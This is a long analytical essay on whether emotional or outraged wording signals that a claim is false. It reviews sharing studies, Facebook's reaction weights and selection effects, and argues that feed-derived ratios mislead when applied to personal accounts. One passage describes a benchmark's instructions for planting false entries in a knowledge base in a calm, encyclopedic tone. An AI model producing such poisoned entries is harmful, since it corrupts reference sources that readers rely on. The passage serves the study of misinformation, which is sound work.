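News organisations may also gain less from emotion than ordinary users do. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that emotional language helped unverified users more than verified and institutional accounts. It also found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed an issue on individuals, but that this effect weakened or reversed when they framed the issue as a governance problem. Talaga and colleagues likewise found that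 negativity helped some outlets and hurt others, so they argue that studies of a single publisher can easily mislead.

### Does outrage help false claims more than true ones?

If outrage helped true and false claims spread equally, people would see outrageous claims more often, but each one would be no more likely to be false. Suppose that strong emotion doubles a claim's audience in the invented stream from the first section, where 60 of the 220 highly emotional claims were false. The 60 false claims and the 160 true ones would both be seen twice as often, so the chance that an emotional claim is false would still be 27%.

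McLoughlin and colleagues asked 730 Americans how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. Participants were more willing to share headlines that evoked high outrage, and the estimated effect was nearly identical for true and false headlines. But the confidence interval for the difference between these two effects runs from −0.31 to 0.31, while the average effect of outrage was only 0.25. Outrage could therefore have increased sharing considerably more for one kind of headline than the other without the experiment detecting it. The high-outrage and low-outrage headlines were also about different events, so something other than outrage may have made people more willing to share some of them.

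On Twitter, posts with outrage in the replies got far more shares, whether they linked to trustworthy sources or to misinformation sources. The relationship was stronger for misinformation in two of the three datasets, but stronger for trustworthy news in the third, where the same users had posted both kinds of link. Popularity may also cause some of the outrage, since a widely shared post gets more replies and so is more likely to get an angry one.

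On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also got more shares from people who hadn't opened them. The same was true of the other emotional reactions and of links from trustworthy sources, which makes the pattern less worrying than if it were limited to anger or misinformation.

*Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2022) provides the best evidence that hostile language helps false claims spread more than true ones. The study measured the language of 10,610 tweets that had started fact-checked rumours about COVID-19. Among false rumours, an increase of one standard deviation in words linked to anger, disgust and contempt went with 27% more retweets. Among true rumours, there was no significant association. If emotion gave false claims in the invented stream a 27% larger audience and true claims no advantage, the chance that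 an emotional claim is false would rise from 27% to 32%.

An earlier paper with one of the same authors complicates this. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) studied the replies in the dataset that Vosoughi and colleagues collected. False rumours with angrier replies did spread further than true ones, but so did false rumours with more positive replies, and disgust had the opposite effect. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because this one measures the replies and the other measures the original tweets. Still, it would be unwise to build a rule on the claim that hostile language gives falsehood a special advantage.

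### Do false claims spread further?

The best-known evidence that false rumours spread faster than true ones comes from Vosoughi and colleagues. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false rumour than a true one, after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The gap remained when the team removed bots. Influential accounts don't explain it either, since the people who spread false rumours had fewer followers on average.

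If 20% of posted claims are false and each false claim gets 1.7 times as many retweets as a true one, about 30% of retweets are of false claims. The 70% is therefore not the chance that a widely shared claim is false.

The overlap between true and false rumours is also large. In the second sample, which the team's students checked, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for cascade size was 0.131. If true and false rumours were equally common, a moderator who judged them only by how many people had spread them would be right at most 57% of the time, by the formula in the previous section. Size is about as useful as disgust in the replies, and less useful than surprise.

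Very large cascades may be a stronger clue. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. But a rumour can also spread because many people post it independently, each starting a new cascade. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. Going by these data, one post with a very high retweet count is more suspicious than the same claim appearing in thousands of separate posts.

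An earlier Facebook study found that true rumours received more shares per rumour than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues mention this study in a note but advise caution, partly because its sample was smaller and it predates the increase in false news after 2013.

### How the choice of claims changes the answer

All of these studies include only claims that someone thought worth checking. Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate an undisputed football score or election result, even if millions of people share it, so the samples miss some of the most widely shared true claims. The base rate of falsehood is also unusual. Pröllochs and colleagues count 82,605 false cascades and 24,409 true ones in the Vosoughi data, so 77% of the cascades with a clear verdict were false.

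The students' sample only partly solves this problem. False rumours spread further in it too, but the students worked from tweets that an algorithm had picked out as rumours, so the sample would still have included little undisputed news.

The result reverses when ordinary users choose what to check. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) used posts that volunteers had assessed in Birdwatch, the Twitter pilot that became Community Notes. Posts judged misleading got about 37% fewer retweets than those judged not misleading. This may be partly because volunteers tend to check posts from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers tend to cover posts from less influential ones. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same reversal, and it remained after adjusting for the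 influence of the accounts.

The last column of this table shows what each result would mean for a reader who sees claims through retweets, using an invented figure of 20% for the share of all posted claims that are false.

| Study | Who chose the claims | Retweeting of false claims, relative to true ones | Chance that a retweeted claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Professional fact-checkers | 1.70 | 30% |
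| Solovev and Pröllochs | Professional fact-checkers, COVID-19 only | 1.16 | 22% |
| *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* | Volunteers on Twitter | 0.63 | 14% |

Under these figures, wide spread can be evidence for or against a claim, so a reader who doesn't know how a claim came to their attention can't tell whether its popularity should make them believe it more or less. A fact-checker whose queue resembles that of Snopes or PolitiFact has better grounds for treating popularity as a mild warning sign.

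### The shape of a cascade

Platforms can see how many people shared a post and whether it spread through one large account or passed from person to person in long chains. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours formed longer chains than true ones, which suggested that platforms might flag any post with a long chain.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this idea by matching true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) reports that the matched true and false stories could not be told apart by their patterns of spread. Once a story's reach is known, its pattern of spread is no further evidence of whether it is true. False stories form deeper chains of sharing because they reach more people, and they reach more people because each person who sees one is more likely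 to pass it on.

A small difference in how readily people share a story can produce a large difference in its reach. Suppose each person who shares a true story leads 0.80 others to share it on average, and each person who shares a false one leads 0.85. The average true cascade would then involve 5 people and the average false one 6.7, a third more. At the tenth step of the chain, the false story would have 1.8 times as many sharers on average. Yet you could not tell from the structure of a single cascade whether the story was true or false. Ugander concluded that flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally.

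Another reason not to rely on shape is that researchers often have to guess it. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster, even if the user had seen the post through someone else. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt more than 40,000 of the Vosoughi cascades under different assumptions about whom each user had retweeted from. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the new versions shared less than a fifth of their links with the originals. The original method assumed that people only retweet accounts they follow, which is doubtful on a platform that recommends posts from strangers. The number of people in a cascade doesn't depend on these guesses, so the findings about size are more reliable than those about depth.

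### What Facebook's ranking did

Platforms also affect how far a post travels by choosing where it appears in people's feeds. From 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted a "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes, according to Merrill and Oremus. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

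This evidence from inside a platform with billions of users supports the idea that angry reactions are a warning sign. But the documents in the report describe angry reactions only as "much more frequent" on such posts, which isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Angry clicks, like angry replies, can also come from people who don't believe a post. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once publicly encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike. "Wow" and "haha" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation, while staff considered "love" and "sad" safer. This fits the replies that Vosoughi and colleagues studied, in which false claims drew more surprise and true claims slightly more sadness.

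Facebook's formula gave extra weight to all five new emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly cites this against the Washington Post's headline, which suggests that Facebook singled out anger. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week, about 26 times as often as "angry", so with equal weights, love earned far more points in total. Anger could still have dominated on political posts, where fewer people click "love".

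Facebook cut the value of the emoji to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then began to see less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't fall. Facebook also made other adjustments, such as no longer counting one-character comments, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the change in the angry emoji's weight. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the improvement was.

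Comments and reshares mattered even more than emoji. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a points system from 2018 in which a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30. The formula rewarded a furious argument as much as a friendly conversation of the same length. One political party in Poland told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's researchers found misinformation "inordinately prevalent among reshares". When Facebook reduced the boost for civic and health posts that it expected people to reshare, less false content spread in early tests.

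Social Media Today reports that, in the same internal research, people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical photo or link. This seems to conflict with Juul and Ugander, who found the length of a chain uninformative. But a typical photo on Facebook might be a holiday picture, which makes no claim that could be false. Much of the fourfold difference may arise because people reshare news and political posts more than family pictures. A post that is several reshares deep is also likely to belong to a large cascade, and Juul and Ugander compared only cascades of equal size.

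Evidence on Facebook's more recent ranking is indirect. Talaga and colleagues argue that if the algorithm favoured negative news, negative posts would get at least as much engagement as others, but they get less. This is some reason to doubt that Facebook was strongly promoting negative news in 2020–2024. However, the team had no data on how many people saw each post, so they couldn't separate the algorithm's choices from people's responses. Most of their data comes from after September 2020, when angry clicks had stopped counting towards a post's ranking, so it is weak evidence about the earlier formula.

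## Why would emotion and falsehood go together?

False claims could be slightly more emotional than true ones because of the people who make them up, the people who pass them on, or how feeds filter what people see. These explanations make different predictions about a claim that has never been in a feed, such as a tenant's account of what the landlord did last night.

### What an inventor can do that a witness can't

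The Reddit hoaxer could invent a "desperation score" and a plan to listen for crying through drivers' phones, while an honest courier could have reported only what the delivery company had actually done. Acerbi (2019) argues more generally, in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, that reality doesn't constrain misinformation, so the people who write it can make it more gripping and memorable than true information. They needn't do so on purpose. If some hoax sites publish gripping stories and others publish dull ones, few people will visit the dull sites, and those sites may close.

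Acerbi took ten prominent articles from the home page of each of 26 websites known for publishing hoaxes. Of these 260 articles, 49% were negative, 42% neutral and 9% positive. About 28% described a threat, 17% had sexual content and 15% contained something disgusting. As an example, Acerbi cites one of the most successful false stories of 2017, about a morgue worker whose colleagues cremated him by mistake while he was napping.

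These figures are what the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence for it because Acerbi had no true articles for comparison. Half the stories on a newspaper's home page might be negative too. Acerbi points out that accidents and violence are common in mainstream reporting, while disgusting and sexual details are rare, so he expects true and false news to differ more in disgust and sex than in threats.

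People who invent stories also have a reason to hold back, since a story that is too shocking loses credibility. Only about 5% of the articles involved anything supernatural. Articles about politics were a third as likely as the others to contain threats, sex, disgust or something that defies common sense (19% compared with 57%). Acerbi suggests that if many of the most revolting stories were about public figures, readers would hardly believe them or someone would quickly debunk them. If he is right, the freedom to invent matters most in stories about people who aren't well known.

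Experiments give less support to the idea that people who invent claims have an advantage. Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, ran four experiments with 4,607 participants in total. In one, an "attention game", people wrote messages to attract as much attention as possible. The researchers randomly told each writer to use information they believed to be true, to use information they believed to be false, or to write whatever they liked. Other participants were more willing to share the messages that writers had intended to be true. According to Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, writers who relaxed the truth to get attention gained no engagement by it. Positive emotion and how far a message encouraged social interaction were the main drivers of sharing, so outrage wasn't the obvious choice for a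 writer.

This is good evidence that lying doesn't make the average person more captivating, but weaker evidence about hoaxes that succeed online. Those are the best of a very large number of attempts, some by people with a lot of practice. The average liar could be worse than the average truthful writer at getting attention even if the best liars are better than anyone.

Journalists also have more freedom than the theory suggests, because they choose which events to report. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, used language models to write articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream news, some exaggerated, and some contained fabrications. The fabrications strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than the selected facts did. An editor who can pick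 from thousands of real crimes can probably find one as horrifying as anything a hoaxer would invent. A courier or a tenant has much less choice, because they have only their own experience to report.

Someone who invents a claim can also choose to sound calm. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, includes instructions for planting false entries in a knowledge base. These call for a "dry, factual, encyclopedic tone" and for names, dates and numbers that make the claim more believable. Other instructions call for changing exactly one fact in a real article and keeping the original tone. The false version is then about as emotional as the true one, so the likelihood ratio for emotional wording is close to 1. How emotional a lie is depends on the liar's goal. Emotional wording can help someone who wants clicks, but someone who wants to corrupt a reference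 work has a reason to avoid it.

If fabrication explains the link, false claims should have more shocking content than true ones even before anyone shares them. Nobody has measured that properly. The wording of true and false claims barely differed in Reali's Spanish articles and Schlicht's PolitiFact statements. This is only slight evidence against a strong effect, because someone who invents a shocking event could describe it in plain words.

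### Interesting if true

Nieman Lab's *Interesting if true* (2021) suggests that nearly every journalist has been tempted by a tip that sounds slightly implausible but would be fascinating if true. It describes a study by Altay, de Araujo and Mercier, who tested whether ordinary readers feel the same temptation. In three experiments, 904 people saw true and fake news stories and rated how accurate each one was, how interesting it would be if true, and how likely they were to share it.

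People were more willing to share stories they thought were accurate, and also stories that would be interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true. Overall they still preferred to share true news, so the fake stories' extra interest didn't make up for seeming less accurate.

One of the three researchers, as Yesilaltay (2020), in the talk *Fake news and misinformation*, gave a reason why people hesitate. Sharing fake news damages a person's reputation in a way that is difficult to repair. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could favour interesting falsehoods. Suppose that sharing a false story costs someone 4 points of reputation, that sharing a dull true story earns 1 point, and that sharing a fascinating true story earns 4. Sharing is worthwhile when

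chance that the story is true × gain > chance that it is false × cost

The dull story is worth sharing only if its chance of being true is above 80%, but 50% is enough for the fascinating one. A sensible person who cares about their reputation will therefore share fascinating stories on evidence that they would consider too weak for a dull one.

However, this explanation links emotion to falsehood only to the extent that emotional claims are also interesting. The death of a stranger's grandmother is sad but wouldn't interest most people, while a cheap cure for baldness would interest many without stirring much emotion. The explanation fits surprise better than anger or grief, and surprise was the emotion that best distinguished replies to false rumours from replies to true ones in Vosoughi and colleagues' data.

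The experiments don't explain why the fake stories were more interesting. The people who made them up may have written them that way. It's also possible that fact-checkers mostly investigate false stories that have already spread, and that the dull ones went unnoticed.

### How a filter can create the link

The third explanation is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated features become related among the cases that pass a selection. It can work even if false claims start out no more emotional or interesting than true ones. McElreath, in *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, uses the paradox to explain why the most newsworthy scientific studies seem to be the least trustworthy. If reviewers care about both qualities, a study can get through by being very newsworthy or very trustworthy, and few studies are both. A study that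 got through without being newsworthy therefore probably did so because it was trustworthy.

An online version of *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* includes a simulation of this. It gives 200 imaginary grant proposals random, unrelated scores for newsworthiness and trustworthiness, then funds the 10% with the highest total. Among the 20 funded, the correlation between the two scores is −0.77. Anyone who saw only those 20 would conclude that newsworthy research tends to be less trustworthy.

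Scientific publishing may be a real case of this. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers in leading journals whose results failed to replicate received more citations than papers whose results held up. The gap was about 16 citations a year, at a time when papers in *Nature* and *Science* averaged around 40. Experts are good at predicting which results will replicate, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept the others because reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results. A 2024 blog post with the same title accepts this as plausible but objects to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" on the basis of a replication study. The pattern doesn't prove that selection is responsible, since researchers who chase exciting results might also do less careful work.

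Social media could filter claims in a similar way. In an invented example, people make 1,000 claims, of which 20% are false. Among both the true and the false claims, 20% are intense, meaning highly emotional, and the rest are flat. People share intense claims without much thought, so 20% of them reach the feed, whether true or false. People share flat claims only if they are worth knowing, so 10% of the true ones reach the feed and only 1% of the false ones.

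| Invented example | Claims made | Chance of reaching the feed | Claims in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense and false | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Intense and true | 160 | 20% | 32 |
| Flat and false | 160 | 1% | 1.6 |
| Flat and true | 640 | 10% | 64 |

Among all 1,000 claims, emotion is no evidence of falsehood, because 20% of false claims and 20% of true ones are intense, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. In the feed, 8 of the 40 intense claims are false (20%), compared with 1.6 of the 65.6 flat ones (2.4%). Of the 9.6 false claims in the feed, 83% are intense, compared with 33% of the 96 true ones. The likelihood ratio in the feed is therefore 2.5, even though false claims were not written more emotionally than true ones.

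Of the intense claims in the feed, 20% are false, the same share as among all the intense claims people made. The filter made the flat claims more reliable by removing nearly all the false ones. Intense claims in this feed are therefore less reliable than flat ones, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that intense claims attract liars.

The ratio rises because intensity makes a false claim 20 times as likely to reach the feed, but a true claim only twice as likely.

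If a much milder filter let through 5% of flat false claims instead of 1%, the ratio in the feed would still be 1.5. That is close to the rough estimates of 1.4 to 1.6 for outrage at misinformation sources in the tweets that McLoughlin and colleagues studied. Selection alone could therefore account for a gap of that size, though this doesn't show that it does.

Whether real feeds work like this depends partly on whether people can recognise dull falsehoods, which they probably can to some extent. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 experimental articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. But researchers had asked these participants to judge accuracy, and people scrolling through a feed may not think about it.

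The filter also has to let false claims through more easily when they are intense. The evidence from retweets and experiments is mixed on that, but an equal boost to true and false claims can be enough. Suppose 10% of flat true claims and 5% of flat false ones get through, and intensity adds ten percentage points to each. A true claim's chance of getting through doubles to 20%, a false claim's triples to 15%, and the ratio in the feed is about 1.3.

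Claims about science are often filtered more than once, because reviewers choose which papers to publish and journalists then choose which of those to report. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* uses computer models to study the journalists' choice and finds that standard journalistic practices can significantly distort what the public believes, even when the people in the model have no confirmation bias.

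### Claims that never went through a feed

If selection produces much of the link, a likelihood ratio measured in a viral feed doesn't carry over to a claim about someone's own life. Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant, in great distress, that the landlord cut off the heating in January while her baby was ill. She didn't find this story in a feed, so no crowd of sharers has filtered out the dull false stories. Her claim is like one of the original 1,000, where intensity made no difference to whether a claim was false.

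An assistant that had learned the ratio of 2.5 from viral posts would raise its estimate of the chance that the tenant's story is false from 20% to 38%. Yet among the original 1,000 claims, 20% of the intense ones are false, so its credence in the story would be 62% when it should be 80%. The error would come entirely from applying the ratio outside the viral posts it was learned from.

The same mistake is possible with a claim that did come from the feed. Only 9% of the feed's claims are false, compared with 20% of the original pool, because the filter removed so many flat false claims. The ratio and the base rate have to come from the same set of claims, so the correct calculation applies the ratio of 2.5 to the feed's 9%, which gives 20%. Applying it to the pool's 20% gives 38% again.

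A single conversation with an assistant can contain both kinds of claim. If a user pastes in a viral post and asks whether it is true, a feed has already selected that claim, which isn't the case when a user describes their own eviction. People also select what they tell an assistant, since they are more likely to mention an eviction than an ordinary day. This selection makes intense claims more common, but it doesn't make them less reliable unless people are also less careful about the truth when a story is intense.

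Fabrication, unlike selection, could still matter for personal claims. Someone who invents a cruel landlord can make him as cruel as they like, whereas a real tenant is limited to what her landlord did. The ratio for personal claims could therefore be above 1, but it has to be estimated from evidence about those claims, not from viral posts, because nobody can tell how much of the ratio for viral posts is due to fabrication and how much to selection.

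### Why the most disputed cases get the most attention

Scott Alexander's essay *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014; republished by the New Statesman in 2015 as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*) describes a different kind of selection, in which claims spread because people disagree about them. The essay begins with the animal rights group PETA, which offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they stopped eating meat. The press was furious. Vegan Outreach does similar work responsibly, and Alexander says nobody has heard of it. Nearly everyone dislikes cruelty to animals, so a sober campaign against it gives people nothing to argue about.

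Alexander applies this to a rape allegation at the University of Virginia that Rolling Stone published and that was later discredited. Some studies estimate that 2% to 8% of rape allegations are false, but Alexander thinks the share must be about ten times higher among those that go extremely viral. He mentions the usual explanation, which is also Acerbi's, that false accusers are free to make their stories as outrageous as possible. He adds that people who want to show a special commitment to victims do better by defending a doubtful allegation, since anyone would believe one backed by video. He also argues that "only controversial things spread", and people fight over doubtful cases.

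Alexander's main comparison is between two killings by American police officers in 2014. Eric Garner died in New York after an officer choked him, and there was a video. A month later an officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and people disagreed bitterly about what had happened. Among white Americans with an opinion, 63% sided with Garner, while 73% sided with the officer who shot Brown. Even conservative commentators on Fox News were troubled by Garner's death. Yet Brown's death dominated the news for months, and Alexander says the media returned to Garner's death only later, as part of the Ferguson story.

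The title refers to a parasite that infects rats, makes them easy for cats to catch, and returns to rats through the cats' droppings. Alexander thinks a controversy can alternate between two hostile groups in the same way. On Tumblr, a user who wanted to insult a post had to republish it to all their followers. Some of those followers would be offended too and republish it with their own insults, until the insults reached the first group.

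Alexander gives no calculation, but the effect of selecting for dispute could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 equally upsetting allegations and 5% are false. People dispute 80% of the 50 false ones and 10% of the 950 true ones, because false accounts are more likely to contain gaps or contradictions. That makes 40 false and 95 true disputed cases. If only disputed cases spread, about 30% of the allegations the public hears about will be false, roughly six times the original rate. Since all the allegations are equally upsetting, this increase can't be due to false accusers telling more dramatic stories.

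When dispute decides what spreads, the intense claims that reach the public are less reliable than average, unlike in the feed of intense and flat claims, where the filter left the intense claims as reliable as before. But the warning sign is the dispute, and this account doesn't make a horrifying claim that nobody contests any less credible. Even dispute is an unreliable sign, because the accused can start one by denying a true allegation.

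Alexander's evidence is a handful of famous cases, and his "only" is too strong. In 2020, the video of a police officer killing George Floyd led to protests around the world, although very few people defended the officer. Alexander also guessed the figure of ten times rather than counting cases. Publicly discredited allegations are easier to remember than those that hold up, which would make the failure rate among famous cases seem higher than it is.

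### When the truth is terrible

Emotion also tends to accompany some true claims. People who have lived through wars, disasters or abuse often speak with great emotion because of what happened to them. Garner's death was shocking, and it was on video. In cases like this, the event that makes the claim true also causes the emotion.

How far this offsets the other mechanisms depends on how often true claims in a given setting are emotional. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ P(emotional | true), because at most 100% of false claims can be emotional. If 5% of true restaurant reviews are highly emotional, the ratio could be as high as 20. But if 80% of true reports from a city under bombardment are highly emotional, the ratio can't exceed 1.25. Even if every false report from the city were highly emotional, noticing the emotion would raise a 20% chance of falsehood only to 24%.

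The ratio could also fall below 1. Someone who makes up a report and has never been through a bombardment may write something flatter than a survivor would, or may choose a calm tone to sound credible. If only 60% of the false reports from the city were highly emotional, the ratio would be 0.75, and emotion would be weak evidence that a report was true.

Emotional wording is especially uninformative once a listener knows what the claim is about. A parent who says that a school ignored a serious assault on their child will probably sound distraught if it happened, and someone inventing the story would know to sound distraught too. The same tone is more surprising in a complaint about a late parcel, which doesn't usually cause such distress. The writer might be exaggerating, or the parcel might have contained something urgent, such as medicine.

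## Do people already distrust emotional claims, and are they right to?

People who advise suspicion of emotional claims assume that readers otherwise believe such claims too readily. If readers already distrust emotional language, a warning could make them doubt too many true claims. In experiments that change only the wording of a claim, people tend to believe the emotional version slightly less. The common view that emotion makes people gullible is based mainly on studies of how readers feel, not of how claims are written.

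### Does feeling emotional make people gullible?

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 states, such as "scared", "proud" and "hostile", and then showed them 20 political headlines, half of them fake. People who felt more emotional rated the fake headlines as more accurate, whether their emotions were positive or negative, but ratings of the real headlines were almost unrelated to mood. On a scale from 1 to 4, the predicted rating of fake headlines rose from 1.5 for people with the least negative emotion to about 2.5 for those with the most.

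To test whether emotion was the cause, Martel and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,884 people. They told some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason, and three experiments also had a control group. Fake headlines averaged 2.32 out of 6 in the emotion group and 2.20 in the control group. The team calls this a 10% increase, measured from the bottom of the scale, but both averages are close to 2, which meant "probably false". Belief in real headlines didn't change significantly. The overall effect on discernment (how much more people believe true claims than false ones) narrowly missed significance, and the one experiment that recruited from a different pool found no effect. The team also admits that the instructions were "somewhat heavy-handed", so participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

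Lühring and colleagues looked for the same link with mood among their Austrian participants and found none. Both results could be right, because Lühring's study asked about mood over the past few days, while Martel and colleagues asked about mood at that moment. Lühring's study also used news about COVID-19 instead of American politics.

False news items made participants angrier than real ones. When participants wrote down their first thoughts, the words that most distinguished reactions to false news included the German for "bullshit", "nonsense" and "fake", so much of the anger seems to have come from people who had spotted the falsehood. But the more anxious a false item made someone, the more accurate they tended to think it. People with more misconceptions about COVID-19 were angrier at the real news. Fewer than 5% of the sample were unvaccinated, so a group with more vaccine sceptics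 might have directed much more of its anger at accurate reports.

Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, asked 998 people to choose emojis for how each of 16 political headlines made them feel. People were more likely to believe headlines that stirred some emotion in them. Compared with headlines that stirred none, the odds of belief were about three times as high for true headlines and four times as high for false ones, so people were slightly worse at telling the two apart. But belief can also cause emotion, since a report of a politician taking bribes is more upsetting to someone who thinks it happened. Anger was again an exception, as it went with better discernment, at least for headlines that clashed with the reader's politics.

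If emotion were causing the mistakes, calming people down should reduce them. In three further experiments with 6,702 people in total, Bago and colleagues told some participants to read the headlines without showing any feelings. This didn't make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. That is some evidence against emotion as the cause, but the team didn't check whether the instruction changed what people felt, and people can hide an emotion without feeling it any less.

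In the same data, feeling some emotion in response to one of the 24 headlines was almost useless for telling whether it was fake. Participants reported an emotion for 69.9% of the fake headlines they saw and 68.7% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

### The same claim in charged and flat wording

None of these studies changed how a claim was written, but Phillips and colleagues compared emotionally charged and flat versions of the same claims in three experiments with 2,516 participants in total. They found that people believed the charged versions less, although they had set out to study whether emotional claims are harder to correct.

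| Participants | What each person rated | Drop in belief with charged wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | Three false claims, all charged or all flat | 4.1% |
| 1,002 | Four false claims, two charged and two flat | 9.8% |
| 509 | 32 headlines, half of them true and half of them charged | 7.5% |

The difference between 4.1% and 9.8% may be less meaningful than it looks. Among people who saw no fact-check, charged wording lowered belief by almost the same amount in both experiments, 0.33 and 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The percentages may include participants who saw a fact-check first, whose belief the wording affected much less.

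Fact-checks reduced belief in the flat versions more than in the charged ones. The effect on charged versions was 41% smaller in one experiment and 33% smaller in the other. Phillips and colleagues think this is because people already doubted the charged versions, though they add that belief in those versions started near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. Either way, false claims in calm language seem to need fact-checks most.

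Only the experiment with 32 headlines included true ones. Charged wording lowered belief in the false headlines by 0.35 points on a six-point scale, but it also lowered belief in the true ones by 0.14. Readers therefore became better at telling the two apart, as the gap in average belief between true and false headlines grew from 1.79 points to 2.00.

The effect of charged wording on belief varies widely between claims. Phillips and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each claim and found an I² of 89%, which means that about 89% of the variation in those estimates reflects real differences between claims rather than chance. Charged wording lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, with a standard deviation between claims of about 0.27. If the effects follow a bell curve, charged wording would increase belief in about one claim in five. The team had too few claims to work out which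 ones.

It is also unclear whether readers were responding to the emotion they felt or to the writing style. In the experiment with four claims per person, one version in every pair used charged language, but only some pairs differed clearly in how much negative emotion they provoked. Phillips and colleagues report in their results that the drop in belief was two-thirds smaller for the pairs that differed clearly, but they write in their discussion that these pairs drew more scepticism, "if anything". These statements contradict each other, and the reported coefficient supports the one in the results.

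Charged language may make readers suspicious mainly when it fails to move them. A writer who calls a parking fine "horrifying" may seem manipulative, while one who uses the same word about a school fire may seem accurate. But the comparison involves only ten pairs of claims, five of each kind, and the claims differ so much that the result could easily be misleading.

Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers may take emotional language as a sign that the writer is less educated or of lower social class. Lühring and colleagues offer a broader explanation, "open vigilance", the theory that people are wary of new information until it passes certain checks, such as whether it fits what they already know and comes from someone they trust. If emotion reliably made people gullible, anyone could exploit them by sounding upset, so people would benefit from learning to resist it.

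### Emotional corrections on X

Phillips and colleagues also looked for this distrust outside the laboratory, in 58,358 Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to posts on X. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A computer model scored the share of negative language in each note. The predicted chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 0.63 for notes at the 10th percentile of negative language (about 7%) to 0.49 for notes at the 90th (about 60%). Positive language made less difference, with the chance falling from 0.58 to 0.54 between the same percentiles.

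However, a volunteer might believe a note and still rate it less helpful because it is rude. Nobody wrote calm and angry versions of the same note to compare, so the notes with more negative language may also have been worse in other ways, such as having weaker evidence.

The posts that the notes were correcting showed the opposite pattern. Their expected number of retweets rose by about a third, from 2,281 to 3,047, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of negative language. People may share an angry post without considering whether it is true, and then doubt it if someone asks. This would explain how emotional language can help a post spread and still make it less credible. *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?* (Sun and Xie, 2026) pooled 31 studies and similarly found that anxiety correlated more strongly with sharing misinformation (0.34) than did any of the other four influences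 examined, including whether the misinformation fitted people's existing views.

### Is the discount about the right size?

In the experiment with true headlines, every headline had a charged and a flat version, and participants were equally likely to see either. Charged wording was therefore no evidence of whether a headline was true (its likelihood ratio was exactly 1), and a participant who knew this would have ignored the wording. People must already have had the habit of discounting charged language, and whether it is a good habit depends on the claims they usually encounter.

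Discernment improved even though the wording carried no information, possibly because readers combined the wording with what they already knew. Someone who remembers a true story from the news has little reason to care how a headline phrases it, while charged language might be enough to make an unsure reader disbelieve it.

A rough calculation suggests that readers discount emotional headlines slightly too much. Emotional wording lowered ratings of true and false headlines together by an average of about 0.25 points on a six-point scale, which spans five points from bottom to top. If the scale ran evenly from 0% to 100% credence, that would be a fall of five percentage points. A fall from 50% to 45% would be justified by a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a fall from 80% to 75% by a ratio of 1.3. The estimates for wording from Schlicht's PolitiFact statements and Reali's Spanish articles were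 only 1.1 and 1.05. But people may not treat the scale as a measure of probability, and the experimenters' emotional versions may have been more extreme than the language in those studies. Even so, the discount is small enough to be reasonable for someone who mostly reads viral posts.

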